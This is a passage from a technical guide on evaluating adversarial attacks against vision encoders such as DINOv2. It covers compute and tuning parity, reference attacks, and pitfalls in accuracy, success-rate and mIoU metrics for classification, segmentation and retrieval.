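With a linear head, the difference between the first two rows hardly matters, because equal numbers of steps require nearly equal computation. The small DINOv2 has 21 million parameters and processes 257 tokens per image, so a forward pass takes roughly 5.4 billion multiplications. A linear segmentation head for 21 classes takes 384 × 21 × 256, or about 2 million. Even after interpolation to full size, the head adds well under 1% to the computation.

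This changes when the "head" is a language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the vision encoder of PaliGemma and skipped its much larger language model, which they present as an advantage of the task-agnostic attack. If the language model made a full pass take five times as much computation as a pass through the encoder, 1,000 steps of the feature attack would take as much as 200 steps of the task-specific one. An evaluator could match the steps to measure how much the attacker gains from knowing the rest of the model, or match the computation to find which attack does more damage with the same resources. Both comparisons are useful, as long as the evaluator says which one produced the figures.

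Some computation happens outside the attack loop. Mean-centring needs one forward pass for each training image in the average, but the attacker computes this average only once. The total also includes all computation for restarts and searches over settings. A feature attack on layer 6 of a 12-layer encoder needs only about half a pass per step, so counting layers is more accurate than counting passes.

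A task-specific attacker can check the head's output after each step and keep the most damaging image. A task-agnostic attacker can't, so the evaluator has to choose that attacker's image by the feature loss. Choosing it by damage to the task would inadvertently give the attacker access to the head. For the same reason, a task-specific attack can stop as soon as it succeeds, while a task-agnostic attack has to use all its steps.

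If the attacker has full access to the encoder, the evaluator can avoid most arguments about computation by running both attacks at several step counts, such as 20, 50, 100 and 250. Once neither result changes by more than about a point from one setting to the next, a difference in steps no longer explains the gap between the attacks. If a result is still improving at the highest step count, it is a lower bound on that attack's strength.

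### Equal tuning

An attack can also win because its developers spent more time tuning it. Step size, starting noise, the number of restarts and the exact form of the loss all affect the result, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. A simple remedy is to try the same number of settings for both attacks on the same pilot images, then fix each attack's settings before the full test.

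The task-agnostic attacker must not use the hidden head for this tuning. The risk is greatest when choosing the layer. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the patch tokens of the small DINOv2 one layer at a time, classification accuracy ranged from 0.1% for the last layer to 72.6% for layer 5. An evaluator who picks the layer by its effect on the test head has used a lot of information about that head. Here, tuning on segmentation would have led to the same choice, because attacking the last layer also gave the lowest segmentation score (11.5, against 50.1 for layer 5). Tuning on a task outside the comparison is therefore a reasonable substitute.

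### An audit: 250 steps against 20

Silva and colleagues report that their attack on attention does slightly more damage to segmentation than SegPGD, a task-specific attack. With the small DINOv2 model on the ADE20K dataset, their attack reduced mIoU to 0.008 and SegPGD reduced it to 0.010. They ran their own attack for 250 iterations with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step.

The SegPGD figures reported by Silva and colleagues match those of Kowalczuk and colleagues in every digit the earlier paper printed. So do the scores on clean images and the figures for DepthPGD, the task-specific attack on depth estimation. Silva and colleagues cite the earlier paper for both attacks and probably copied its 20-step results instead of rerunning the attacks. The table compares the two papers at a budget of 8/255. Lower mIoU and higher depth error mean more damage.

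| Task | DINOv2 encoder | Clean | Task-specific, 20 steps | Kowalczuk's feature attack, 20 steps | Silva's feature attack, 250 steps | Silva's attention attack, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | Small | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | Base | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| Depth error | Small | 0.49 | 2.60 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| Depth error | Base | 0.46 | 2.74 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.35 |

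The reported scores don't support the claimed advantage in segmentation. Kowalczuk and colleagues reported 0.01, which could be rounded from any value between 0.005 and 0.015, and the third decimal in the later paper is just an added zero. SegPGD may therefore have done more damage than the attention attack, even with less than a tenth of the steps. Both scores are also so close to zero that saturation would hide any difference.

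The depth result is stronger evidence because the more effective attack used fewer steps. DepthPGD raised the small encoder's error by 2.11 and the attention attack raised it by 1.01, a relative efficiency of 48%. The relative efficiency was 39% for the base encoder. Running DepthPGD for longer would probably widen the gap. It is unclear whether both papers used the same depth heads. Their clean scores match, but that doesn't settle the question if the scores were copied too.

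Silva and colleagues found that attention is a better target than features for some tasks. Their comparison is fairer, because both versions of their attack used the same optimiser and number of iterations. On COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, the attention attack cut the CIDEr captioning score from 1.29 to 0.08, while the feature attack cut it to 0.19. But their feature attack was weak. Although it ran for 250 steps, it did less damage in all four rows of the table than the 20-step feature attack of Kowalczuk and colleagues. The attention attack has no clear advantage over that stronger feature attack in segmentation or depth estimation.

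Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked the patch tokens for these tasks, which may explain the weakness. The printed loss also has a problem, because it adds the distance between clean and attacked features to a total that the attack minimises. This would pull the features back towards their original values. The code presumably pushes them away from those values, since the attack would otherwise have failed.

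In their retrieval comparison, Silva and colleagues tested three universal attacks at 12/255 and others at 2/255. The universal attacks had six times the budget, but each applied one perturbation to every image and so couldn't adapt to individual images. They kept the correct caption for a COCO image out of first place in 94% to 96% of cases, compared with 99.8% for the combined attack on attention and features. The larger budget favors the universal attacks and the inability to adapt works against them, but these figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

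The comparison with two other attacks, SGA and Co-Attack, is fairer. SGA succeeded in 97.3% of cases and Co-Attack in 94.9% when both were restricted to changing images at 2/255. The combined attack's lead may be real, but the paper gives no step counts for these baselines, so computation could account for some of it.

### What each attacker knows

A comparison should also state what information each attack used. The table covers the attacks discussed so far and a few that Silva and colleagues use as baselines.

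| Attack | Encoder weights | Head | True labels | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attack, Pulfer and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feature attack, Kowalczuk and colleagues | Yes | Only the type of task | No | No |
| Attention attack, Silva and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Task-specific attacks, Pulfer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Task-specific attacks, Kowalczuk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
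| Cross-task attack, Zhe and colleagues | Yes | Other tasks' heads | For the other tasks | No |
| SGA, changing images only | Yes | No separate head | Matching captions | Yes |
| Query attacks (NES, SPSA) | No | Outputs only | Not stated | No |

The text column concerns CLIP's text features. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar features. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's features with those of class names such as "a photo of a dog". These text features act as the classification head, so an attacker who knows the class names effectively knows the head. Keeping ordinary class names secret offers little protection because they are easy to guess.

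Knowing the text is also different from being allowed to change it. When SGA could alter both the image and the caption, its success rate on the caption-finding task rose from 97.3% to 99.85%. The 99.85% figure doesn't belong in an equal-budget comparison of image attacks, because the image budget doesn't limit changes to the caption.

### True labels or the system's own answers

A task-specific attack that uses the system's own answer as its reference can accidentally correct a wrong answer, a problem that using true labels avoids.

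The results of Pulfer and colleagues are consistent with this effect. On their ten-class subset of ImageNet, the system misclassified 9.5% of clean images with DINOv2, 14.2% with MSN and 28.5% with MAE (MSN and MAE are two other self-supervised encoders). Accuracy under the task-specific attack was 4.4%, 5.1% and 5.9%, respectively. If all the remaining accuracy came from accidental corrections, the attack would have corrected 46%, 36% and 21% of the wrong answers. That is possible, since the right class often ranks second when a classifier errs, but three encoders are too few to establish it. Splitting the attacked images by whether the system classified the clean version correctly would test it directly.

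A feature attack uses the system's own clean features as its reference, so a task-specific attack that uses the system's own clean answer differs from it only in knowing the head. This makes the system's answer a better choice than the correct answer for measuring how much knowing the head helps the attacker. For the strongest task-specific baseline, the evaluator can run the attack with each answer and keep the more damaging image. In classification, the evaluator can also report results on only the images that the system classifies correctly when they are clean, where the two answers are the same.

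An attacker is more likely to have true labels for some tasks than for others. Anyone can label a photograph "horse", but few attackers could write down the correct depth of every pixel, which researchers usually measure with a sensor. However, an attacker who has the head can always compute the depth map that the system itself predicts.

### When to keep an information advantage

The evaluator should keep the difference in knowledge that the comparison is meant to test and equalise everything else, because attackers with identical knowledge would leave nothing to compare. If the question is how much an attacker gains from stealing the task head, only the task-specific attacker gets the head, and both attacks get the same encoder weights, number of steps and tuning.

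If the question is instead how much damage an outsider can do, the outsider should have everything that is publicly available, not only the encoder. An attacker who knows that the system classifies birds can collect bird photographs, train a new head on the public encoder and use that head to compute the attack. Training such a head takes little compute. Kowalczuk and colleagues, for example, train their linear classifiers for five epochs, or passes through the training data. The resulting attack falls between task-specific and task-agnostic attacks, because it uses knowledge of the task but not of the actual head. A developer who tests only a feature attack may therefore underestimate the damage an outsider can do when the head is secret.

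### Attacks made on one model and used on another

The attacker's copy of the encoder may differ from the one in use. Pulfer and colleagues attacked three public encoders and tested the same attacks on versions that they had fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The table shows classification accuracy under attack, in per cent.

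| Encoder | Attack | Unmodified | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Task-agnostic | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2 | Task-specific | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Task-agnostic | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE | Task-specific | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Task-agnostic | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN | Task-specific | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

The task-agnostic attack does better only on the unmodified DINOv2, where the reference attack was probably weak. The choice of reference answer may explain this weakness, and so may the loss. Pulfer and colleagues use the margin between two probabilities, which barely respond to small changes in the image when a classifier is almost certain of its answer. The gradient can then become too small to be useful. Rerunning the attack with cross-entropy, and with a margin between the head's raw outputs, would show whether the 4.4% remains.

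After LoRA fine-tuning, the task-specific attack is stronger on all three encoders. Accuracy under this attack rises by less than one point, compared with 4 to 10 points under the task-agnostic attack. This is probably because the fine-tuned system still classifies ImageNet images, as the original head did. The task-specific attack concentrates on features that matter for ImageNet classes, and fine-tuning for ImageNet is likely to preserve those features. Fine-tuning for another task, such as segmentation, might reverse the result, but the experiment doesn't cover that case.

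Full fine-tuning removes most of the effect of both attacks, though the size of the improvement is hard to judge because the table does not include clean accuracy for the fine-tuned systems. Fine-tuned MAE scores 87.3% under attack, well above the 71.5% that the unmodified system reached on clean images, so fine-tuning evidently made the classifier more accurate as well as harder to attack. Computing relative efficiency after fine-tuning requires the new clean accuracy.

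An attack's success also depends on whether the attacker's copy has been trained to resist attacks. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine transfer attacks across 181 classifiers, some with defences and some without. Attacks worked better when the attacker's model and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, attacks made on undefended models lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points more on CIFAR-10, and 25 points more on ImageNet, than attacks made on the best defended model. Against defended targets, attacks made on even the least effective defended model lowered accuracy more than those made on undefended models, by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

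Fenaux and colleagues calculate that tests using only undefended source models can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. They conclude that defenders may benefit from not revealing whether a model has a defence. For a shared encoder, the evaluator should therefore generate both attacks on a standard copy and a robust copy. If the developer keeps the defence secret, the attacker doesn't know which copy is the better source, so the evaluator should report the results from both instead of picking the better one for the attacker.

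### Unfair practices in transfer tests

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and reruns many of them in a common framework. Some failed to beat established baselines, which suggests that the original comparisons were unfair. The review identifies four practices to avoid, all of which can affect a comparison of task-specific and task-agnostic attacks.

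One mistake is to compare methods from different categories as if they were alternatives. A new loss and a new way of transforming the input can be combined, so comparing one against the other shows little about either. Pulfer and colleagues avoid this by running each solver with both losses. In their iBOT tests, the reversal between PGD and SIA described earlier for DINOv2 also appears on the other two target encoders. If they had compared only PGD with the task loss and SIA with the feature loss, they would have credited the feature loss with an improvement that came mostly from SIA.

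Outdated model weights can also skew the comparison. Torchvision's recent ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to attack, so two papers that both name "ResNet-50" may have attacked different models. Testing images before saving them to a file can also skew the comparison, because they can still have fractional pixel values at that point.

Finally, a comparison can leave out how much computation each attack uses. Many recent attacks compute gradients on several altered copies of the image at every step. The review's benchmark doesn't fully solve this problem, because its standard setting for untargeted attacks fixes the number of iterations at 10, not the number of passes through the model. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the gradient steps, succeeded 38.3% of the time on average across 13 models and defences. VMI-FGSM, which also samples gradients at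 points around the image, succeeded 52.7% of the time but used more passes.

Giving more steps to the attack that needs less computation doesn't necessarily make a transfer test fairer. In the same benchmark, a single large gradient step on a ResNet-50 fooled a VGG-16 network 54.6% of the time, while ten smaller steps fooled it 36.5% of the time. The ten steps had a higher success rate on the ResNet-50 itself (99.6% against 49.2%), so they probably overfitted the perturbation to that model. For transfer tests, the evaluator should tune the number of steps separately for each attack, using models that won't appear in the final test, and set the same maximum number of passes for both.

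## Measuring damage to classification and segmentation

Relative efficiency is a ratio of two drops in performance, so any flaw in the metric or the reference attack affects it. In classification, the main risk is that papers use one name for several metrics. Segmentation is harder to attack because the attacker has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more at once. There is also more than one way to average the segmentation score.

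### Accuracy and attack success rate

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the system labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, but papers differ on what counts as success and which images to include.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. An attack makes it wrong on 720 of the 900. Of the 100 images it already had wrong, the attack accidentally corrects 10, moves 60 to another wrong class and leaves 30 unchanged. Accuracy under attack is (180 + 10)/1,000, or 19%. The success rate depends on the definition:

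| What counts as success | Images in the denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack, wrong after it | The 900 first classified correctly | 80% |
| Right before the attack, wrong after it | All 1,000 | 72% |
| Any change of prediction | All 1,000 | 79% |
| Wrong after the attack | All 1,000 | 81% |

The last definition credits the attack with the classifier's own mistakes. An attack that changed nothing would still score 10%.

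The choice of damage measure matters more when clean accuracy is low. If a task-specific attack reduces a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 10% and a task-agnostic attack reduces it from 70% to 40%, the drops are 60 and 30 points, so the task-agnostic attack's relative efficiency is 50%. If neither attack accidentally corrects a misclassified image, their success rates on the images first classified correctly are 86% and 43%, also a ratio of 50%. But the shares of all images that are wrong after the attack are 90% and 60%, a ratio of 67%. An evaluator should therefore compute relative efficiency from drops in accuracy. When a paper gives only a success rate s on the images first classified correctly, accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy times (1 − s), under the same assumption.

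### Zero and chance

A classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time. An attack that makes the classifier assign every image to one class also leaves accuracy at 10%, because the images that belong to that class are still classified correctly.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* trains a network to perturb each image so that the encoder gives it the features of one chosen target image. When the attacker's data and the task's data both came from CIFAR-10, practically every image ended up in the target class, and accuracy was 10.21% for all ten encoders. The classes in the standard CIFAR-10 test set are equal in size, so putting every image in one class should give exactly 10%. The paper doesn't explain the extra 0.21 points. Since they appear with every encoder, they probably come from the test images, which may be a subset with slightly uneven classes.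 The lowest accuracy was 9.99% on STL-10 and 6.48% on Animals-10, whose classes differ in size.

An untargeted attack can lower accuracy further because it can push each image into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. In tests by Pulfer and colleagues, attacking the patch tokens of the small DINOv2 reduced accuracy to 0.1% on Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes. Accuracy so far below chance means the attack didn't simply erase the class information, because the classifier would then sometimes have been right by luck.

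Zero is the right floor for untargeted attacks, but comparing a targeted attack with an untargeted reference understates the targeted attack's effectiveness. For example, if the reference reduces accuracy from 90% to 0% and the targeted attack reduces it from 90% to 10%, the targeted attack's relative efficiency is 89%, even though it achieved its aim on every image.

The choice of denominator can also inflate targeted success rates. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* divides by all the attacked images, including those that already belonged to the target class. With ten equal classes and an accurate classifier, an attack that did nothing would score about 10%. In one of the paper's weakest results, 21.2% of Animals-10 images ended up in the target class. If that class makes up 6.48% of the images and all of them stayed in it, the success rate on the other images was 15.7%.

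A very low targeted success rate can also hide a strong untargeted attack. When the researchers replaced the network with one fixed perturbation for all images, the targeted success rate on Animals-10 was 0.00% for the BYOL encoder. Unperturbed images would normally score higher because some belong to the target class, so the perturbation was evidently changing the predictions for those images too. Evaluators should exclude images whose clean prediction is already the target class, and report ordinary accuracy alongside the targeted rate.

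### Why cross-entropy is a weak loss for segmentation

A segmentation head classifies every pixel, but the sum of the cross-entropies over all pixels, the obvious attack loss, works badly. Croce and colleagues explain that a pixel's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the head gives to the correct class. This loss has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising the total by lowering p on pixels that are already misclassified. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the loss without changing the predicted class, whereas lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 adds only 0.4 but may change the prediction.

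The gradients favour wrong pixels too. With K classes, the gradient v of one pixel's loss with respect to the head's raw outputs satisfies

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖v‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

Both limits rise as p falls. With 21 classes, the gradient's length is between 0.10 and 0.33 when p = 0.9, and between 1.01 and 1.40 when p = 0.01. At this stage of the calculation, a pixel that is already badly misclassified therefore has at least three times as much influence as one that is still classified correctly with high confidence. Ordinary classification doesn't have this problem because each image has only one label to change.

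The usual remedy is to give misclassified pixels less weight. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit under five losses, assuming one other class has all the remaining probability. Only the ratios within a column matter, because PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient.

| p | Pixel is | Cross-entropy | SegPGD, halfway | CosPGD | Jensen–Shannon | Masked cross-entropy |
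|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | Right | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Wrong | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD multiplies the loss of each correct pixel by 1 − λ and the loss of each wrong pixel by λ, where

λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

at step t of T. In a run of 100 steps, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at step 51 and 0.495 at the last. The wrong pixels regain their weight because some of them would otherwise drift back to the correct label. By the end, SegPGD is almost the same as plain cross-entropy.

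In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) object to the abrupt switch between right and wrong because it can make the gradient change direction from step to step. CosPGD instead multiplies each pixel's loss by a smooth weight, the cosine between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This weight equals the correct class's probability divided by the length of the probability vector, so it is close to 1 for a confidently right pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one. The same idea works for tasks such as estimating motion, where a prediction is never simply right or wrong.

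Anyone who implements CosPGD should check whether the gradient passes through this weight. The table treats the weight as a constant. If the gradient does pass through it, the attack maximises the product of the weight and the loss. With two classes, this product is 0.49 at p = 0.5, 0.51 at p = 0.4 and 0.25 at p = 0.1, so the attack would pull confidently wrong pixels back towards the decision boundary.

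Published results disagree about whether SegPGD or CosPGD is the stronger attack. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, on Pascal VOC at about 8/255. After 100 steps, PGD left an mIoU of 6.79, SegPGD left 2.69 and CosPGD left almost 0. Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD for 300 steps on six models at three budgets each, and SegPGD did at least as much damage as CosPGD in all 18 cases. They wrote both attacks themselves because they had no published code to use. Their CosPGD formula also applies a sigmoid to the model's outputs, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use softmax. These differences or the choice of models might explain the reversal. An evaluator can't settle the question from the literature and should run both attacks.

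The number of attack steps can also change which network looks more robust. In tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 with 3 steps of SegPGD, but less robust with 5 or more.

### The three losses in SEA

The first of the three losses in SEA, the ensemble by Croce and colleagues, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. It has an upper limit, and its gradient on the correct class's raw output has the size

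½ · p(1 − p) · log((1 + p)/p)

which approaches zero as p does. Confidently wrong pixels therefore lose their influence automatically, while pixels near the decision boundary keep theirs.

Masked cross-entropy leaves misclassified pixels out of the sum, so the attack targets only pixels that are still classified correctly. However, once a pixel is left out, it can revert to the correct class. The third loss, balanced masked cross-entropy, also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training set. It targets mIoU, as explained below.

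Croce and colleagues suggest that masking works best at large budgets, where misclassified pixels are so far from the decision boundary that they rarely become correct again. Their results for a robust Pascal VOC model fit this explanation. At 4/255, the Jensen–Shannon attack left 88.7% of pixels correct and masked cross-entropy left 89.2%. At 12/255, they left 38.6% and 31.5%, respectively.

SEA also shrinks epsilon as each attack runs. The attack takes 90 steps at twice the permitted epsilon, 90 at 1.5 times and 120 at the permitted value, projecting the perturbation into the smaller set at each change so that the final image stays within the budget. In nearly every test, this schedule lowered accuracy further than 300 steps at a constant epsilon or three restarts of 100 steps did. If the reference attack uses this schedule, the task-agnostic attack should use it too.

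More steps add little. Going from 300 to 500 steps per attack lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points.

Plain cross-entropy is not always the weakest loss, however. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks at 8/255, including an earlier version of SEA with four losses. Cross-entropy with the Adam optimiser was the strongest single attack on a DeepLabV3 model for Cityscapes that had trained only on images attacked with SegPGD. It left an mIoU of 23.1 (averaged image by image), compared with 25.1 for the most effective SEA loss, so the optimiser can evidently matter as much as the loss. Another of the ten attacks left an mIoU of 32.8, slightly above the clean score of 32.7. An evaluator who used only that attack would have concluded that the model was fully robust.

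The same imbalance can arise in a task-agnostic attack on the patch tokens. The gradient of the squared L2 distance grows as a token moves farther from its original value, so a few badly distorted patches may dominate the sum. A cosine loss computed separately for each token is bounded, which may spread the damage more evenly. If a feature attack leaves parts of the segmentation map intact, it is worth checking whether the loss is the reason before concluding that the head is robust there.

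### Why mIoU can't be minimised one image at a time

For a given class, let TP be the number of pixels that the system correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it and FN the number it misses. The class's IoU is TP/(TP + FP + FN). Evaluators usually pool these counts over the whole test set, so how much an attack on one image lowers the IoU depends on all the other images.

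Suppose attacks A and B each alter a photograph that has 100 horse pixels. Under A, the system correctly labels 20 of them "horse" and gives no other pixels that label. Under B, it correctly labels 30 but also labels 100 other pixels "horse". The table shows the IoU for the horse class when this photograph is the whole test set, and when the rest of the test set adds 1,000 pixels to the denominator.

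| Rest of the test set | IoU with A | IoU with B | More damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20/100 = 20.0% | 30/200 = 15.0% | B |
| No correct horse pixels | 20/1,100 = 1.8% | 30/1,200 = 2.5% | A |
| 900 correct horse pixels | 920/1,100 = 83.6% | 930/1,200 = 77.5% | B |

The attacker can't choose between A and B without knowing what happens to the other images.

Croce and colleagues get round this by attacking an upper bound. If Nₛ = TPₛ + FNₛ is the number of pixels that truly belong to class s, then

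IoUₛ = TPₛ/(TPₛ + FPₛ + FNₛ) ≤ TPₛ/Nₛ

because removing the false positives can only make the denominator smaller. Averaging over K classes, and splitting the correct pixels by image i, gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σₛ TPₛ/Nₛ = (1/K) Σᵢ Σₛ TPₛᵢ/Nₛ

The right-hand side is the class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. Since the attack can't change Nₛ, the sum separates into one term for each image, and the attacker can minimise each term independently. A correctly classified pixel of class s has a weight of 1/Nₛ. If one class covers 74% of all pixels and another covers 1%, a correct pixel of the rarer class counts 74 times as much. SEA takes the class sizes from the training set so that the attack doesn't use information about the test set.

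The bound can be loose. If a class has 1,000 pixels and the system finds 300 of them but wrongly assigns 500 other pixels to the class, the class accuracy is 30% and the IoU is 20%. Each misclassified pixel is also a false positive for some other class, but an attacker who targets only the bound has no reason to place those false positives where they lower mIoU most.

Croce and colleagues designed the balanced loss to lower mIoU, and on the robust Pascal VOC model at 8/255 it left an mIoU of 38.4, the lowest of any single attack. But it left 77.4% of pixels correct, almost as many as the weakest attack, CosPGD, at 77.8%. The best reference attack for mIoU can therefore be a poor one for pixel accuracy.

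### Selecting an ensemble's worst case

For pixel accuracy, the ensemble's worst case is easy to find: take the most damaging attack for each image. For mIoU, the choices depend on one another. With three attacks and the 1,449 images in the Pascal VOC validation set, there are 3¹⁴⁴⁹ combinations, a number with almost 700 digits. Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

1. Run every attack on every image, and store the TP, FP and FN counts for each class.
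2. Compute the mIoU of each attack over the whole test set, and start with the images from the attack that has the lowest.
3. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another attack's version if that lowers the mIoU of the whole set.
4. Shuffle the images and repeat until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search is very fast because it only adds and subtracts stored counts. It can miss the best combination, but it still lowered mIoU on the robust model from 38.4 to 34.6. Halmosi and colleagues instead pick the attack that gives the lowest mIoU on each image. This suits an average over images but may not give the lowest pooled score, as the horse example shows.

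The result is at least as strong as every attack in the pool, but an attack outside the pool can be stronger. At 4/255, for example, SegPGD left the robust model with an mIoU of 64.8, and SEA left it with 64.9. The evaluator should therefore add SegPGD, CosPGD and the task-agnostic images to the pool, as in the strengthened reference described earlier. This search requires the head's output and the correct labels, so only the reference can use it.

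### Background pixels

Segmentation datasets often have a background class for everything that isn't a labelled object, and many evaluations leave it out. Croce and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for attacks because an attacker can't restrict the damage to object pixels. They train their models to predict background as an extra class. On ADE20K, clean mIoU on the other 150 classes was 43.8 with or without the background class.

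Including the background can hide severe damage to a segmentation system. Halmosi and colleagues found that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set. If an attack made the system label every pixel "background", pixel accuracy would still be 74%, but mIoU would be only 0.74/21, or 3.5%, because the IoU of each of the 20 object classes would be zero.

One of their DeepLabV3 models, trained on Pascal VOC images attacked with SegPGD, shows the effect. The ten attacks together lowered its accuracy from 79.4% to 48.0% over all pixels, and from 39.7% to 9.5% on object pixels alone. The model therefore kept 61% of its clean accuracy by the first measure and 24% by the second.

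Leaving out the background also has a drawback, because the score then excludes the damage from an attack that makes the system predict objects all over an empty sky. The best approach is to attack all the pixels and report the score both with and without the background.

### Small objects and per-image mIoU

Pooling the pixel counts gives large objects more influence than small ones. Suppose a test set has one photograph with a bird of 9,000 pixels and another with a bird of 1,000 pixels, and the system segments both perfectly before any attack. A task-agnostic attack and a task-specific attack both erase the small bird from the predicted masks, but the task-agnostic attack removes 10% of the large bird while the task-specific attack removes half. Neither creates false positives.

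| Bird IoU | Clean | Task-agnostic attack | Task-specific attack | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled over both images | 100% | 81% | 45% | 35% |
| Averaged over the images | 100% | 45% | 25% | 73% |

The same four attacked images give a relative efficiency of either 35% or 73%.

Halmosi and colleagues found a large difference between pooled and per-image mIoU in two robust Pascal VOC models that Croce and colleagues had trained. Under the ten attacks, the smaller model's pooled mIoU fell from 72.1 to 32.8, while its per-image mIoU fell from 74.1 to 13.2. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that these models remain more accurate on large objects at the expense of small ones. Their example images support this, since small birds disappear from the segmentation while part of a large one remains. In the other robust models they tested, per-image mIoU under attack was generally higher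 than pooled mIoU.

Object size may not explain the whole gap, because pooled mIoU gives every class equal weight, while per-image mIoU gives more weight to classes that appear in many images. Grouping objects by size and measuring the damage to each group would test the effect of size more directly. It would also show whether a feature attack affects small objects differently, which is plausible because a small object may cover only one or two of the encoder's patches.

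Evaluators who report per-image mIoU also need a rule for classes absent from an image. If the system doesn't predict such a class either, its IoU is 0/0. Counting it as 100% would inflate the score, since most Pascal VOC images contain only a few of the 21 classes. Averaging over the classes that appear in either the correct map or the predicted one avoids this.

### How a weak reference flatters the task-agnostic attack

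A weaker reference attack causes a smaller drop, which raises the relative efficiency of every other attack. For example, a task-agnostic attack at 8/255 might lower the robust Pascal VOC model's mIoU from its clean value of 75.9 to 50. The table shows the relative efficiency of this hypothetical attack with each reference that Croce and colleagues tested.

| Reference attack | mIoU under the reference | Relative efficiency of the task-agnostic attack |
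|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 47.3 | 91% |
| SegPGD | 41.4 | 75% |
| Jensen–Shannon only | 41.3 | 75% |
| Masked cross-entropy only | 40.6 | 73% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy only | 38.4 | 69% |
| SEA | 34.6 | 63% |

With CosPGD as the reference, the evaluator would conclude that knowing the head hardly helps. With SEA, the same task-agnostic attack does less than two thirds of the possible damage. (Croce and colleagues give the model's clean mIoU as 75.2 in two other places, which would lower the last figure to 62%.)

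Even SEA may not be the strongest possible attack. Against an ideal reference, the task-agnostic attack's relative efficiency would be between 34% and 63%. The lower limit is the task-agnostic attack's drop divided by the clean score (25.9/75.9), because no reference can push mIoU below zero.

Pulfer and colleagues report two values, 9.2 and 11.8, for their segmentation attack on the small DINOv2, and the same calculation helps here. The next table gives the relative efficiency on segmentation for each value, calculated from a clean mIoU of 81.4, and the lowest it could be with an ideal reference.

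| Attack | mIoU | Reference at 9.2 | Reference at 11.8 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 19.2 | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Patch tokens | 11.6 | 97% | 100% | 86% |
| Class and patch tokens | 13.3 | 94% | 98% | 84% |
| Classification | 19.8 | 85% | 89% | 76% |

The patch-token attack does slightly more damage than the attack that uses the segmentation head if the reference is 11.8, and slightly less if it is 9.2. The paper's main text doesn't state which loss the segmentation attack used. If it was plain cross-entropy summed over pixels, a stronger reference attack would probably lower all these figures.

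Using a stronger task-specific attack as the reference could lower the patch-token attack's 97% by at most 11 points, because the patch-token attack already removes 86% of the clean score. So the finding that it does nearly as much damage as a task-specific attack at 40 dB is fairly safe. The choice of reference would matter much more at a smaller budget, where the attacks leave more of the clean score intact.

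## Measuring damage to retrieval

Unlike classification and segmentation models, retrieval systems often have no task head for a task-specific attacker to exploit, because they rank gallery images by the cosine similarity of their features to the query's. Building a separate reference attack for retrieval therefore takes some extra work.

### Average precision and recall at K

Suppose a gallery has ten images and four of them show the building in the query. Before the attack, these four rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 5th. Average precision (AP) takes the precision at the rank of each relevant image, meaning the share of relevant images among the results up to that rank, and averages these values:

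AP = (1/R) Σⱼ j/rⱼ

Here R is the number of relevant images and rⱼ is the rank of the j-th one. The clean ranking has an AP of (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/5)/4, or 95%. If an attack reverses the ranking, the relevant images move to ranks 6, 8, 9 and 10, and AP falls to (1/6 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10)/4, or 28.8%. The mAP is the mean AP over all queries.

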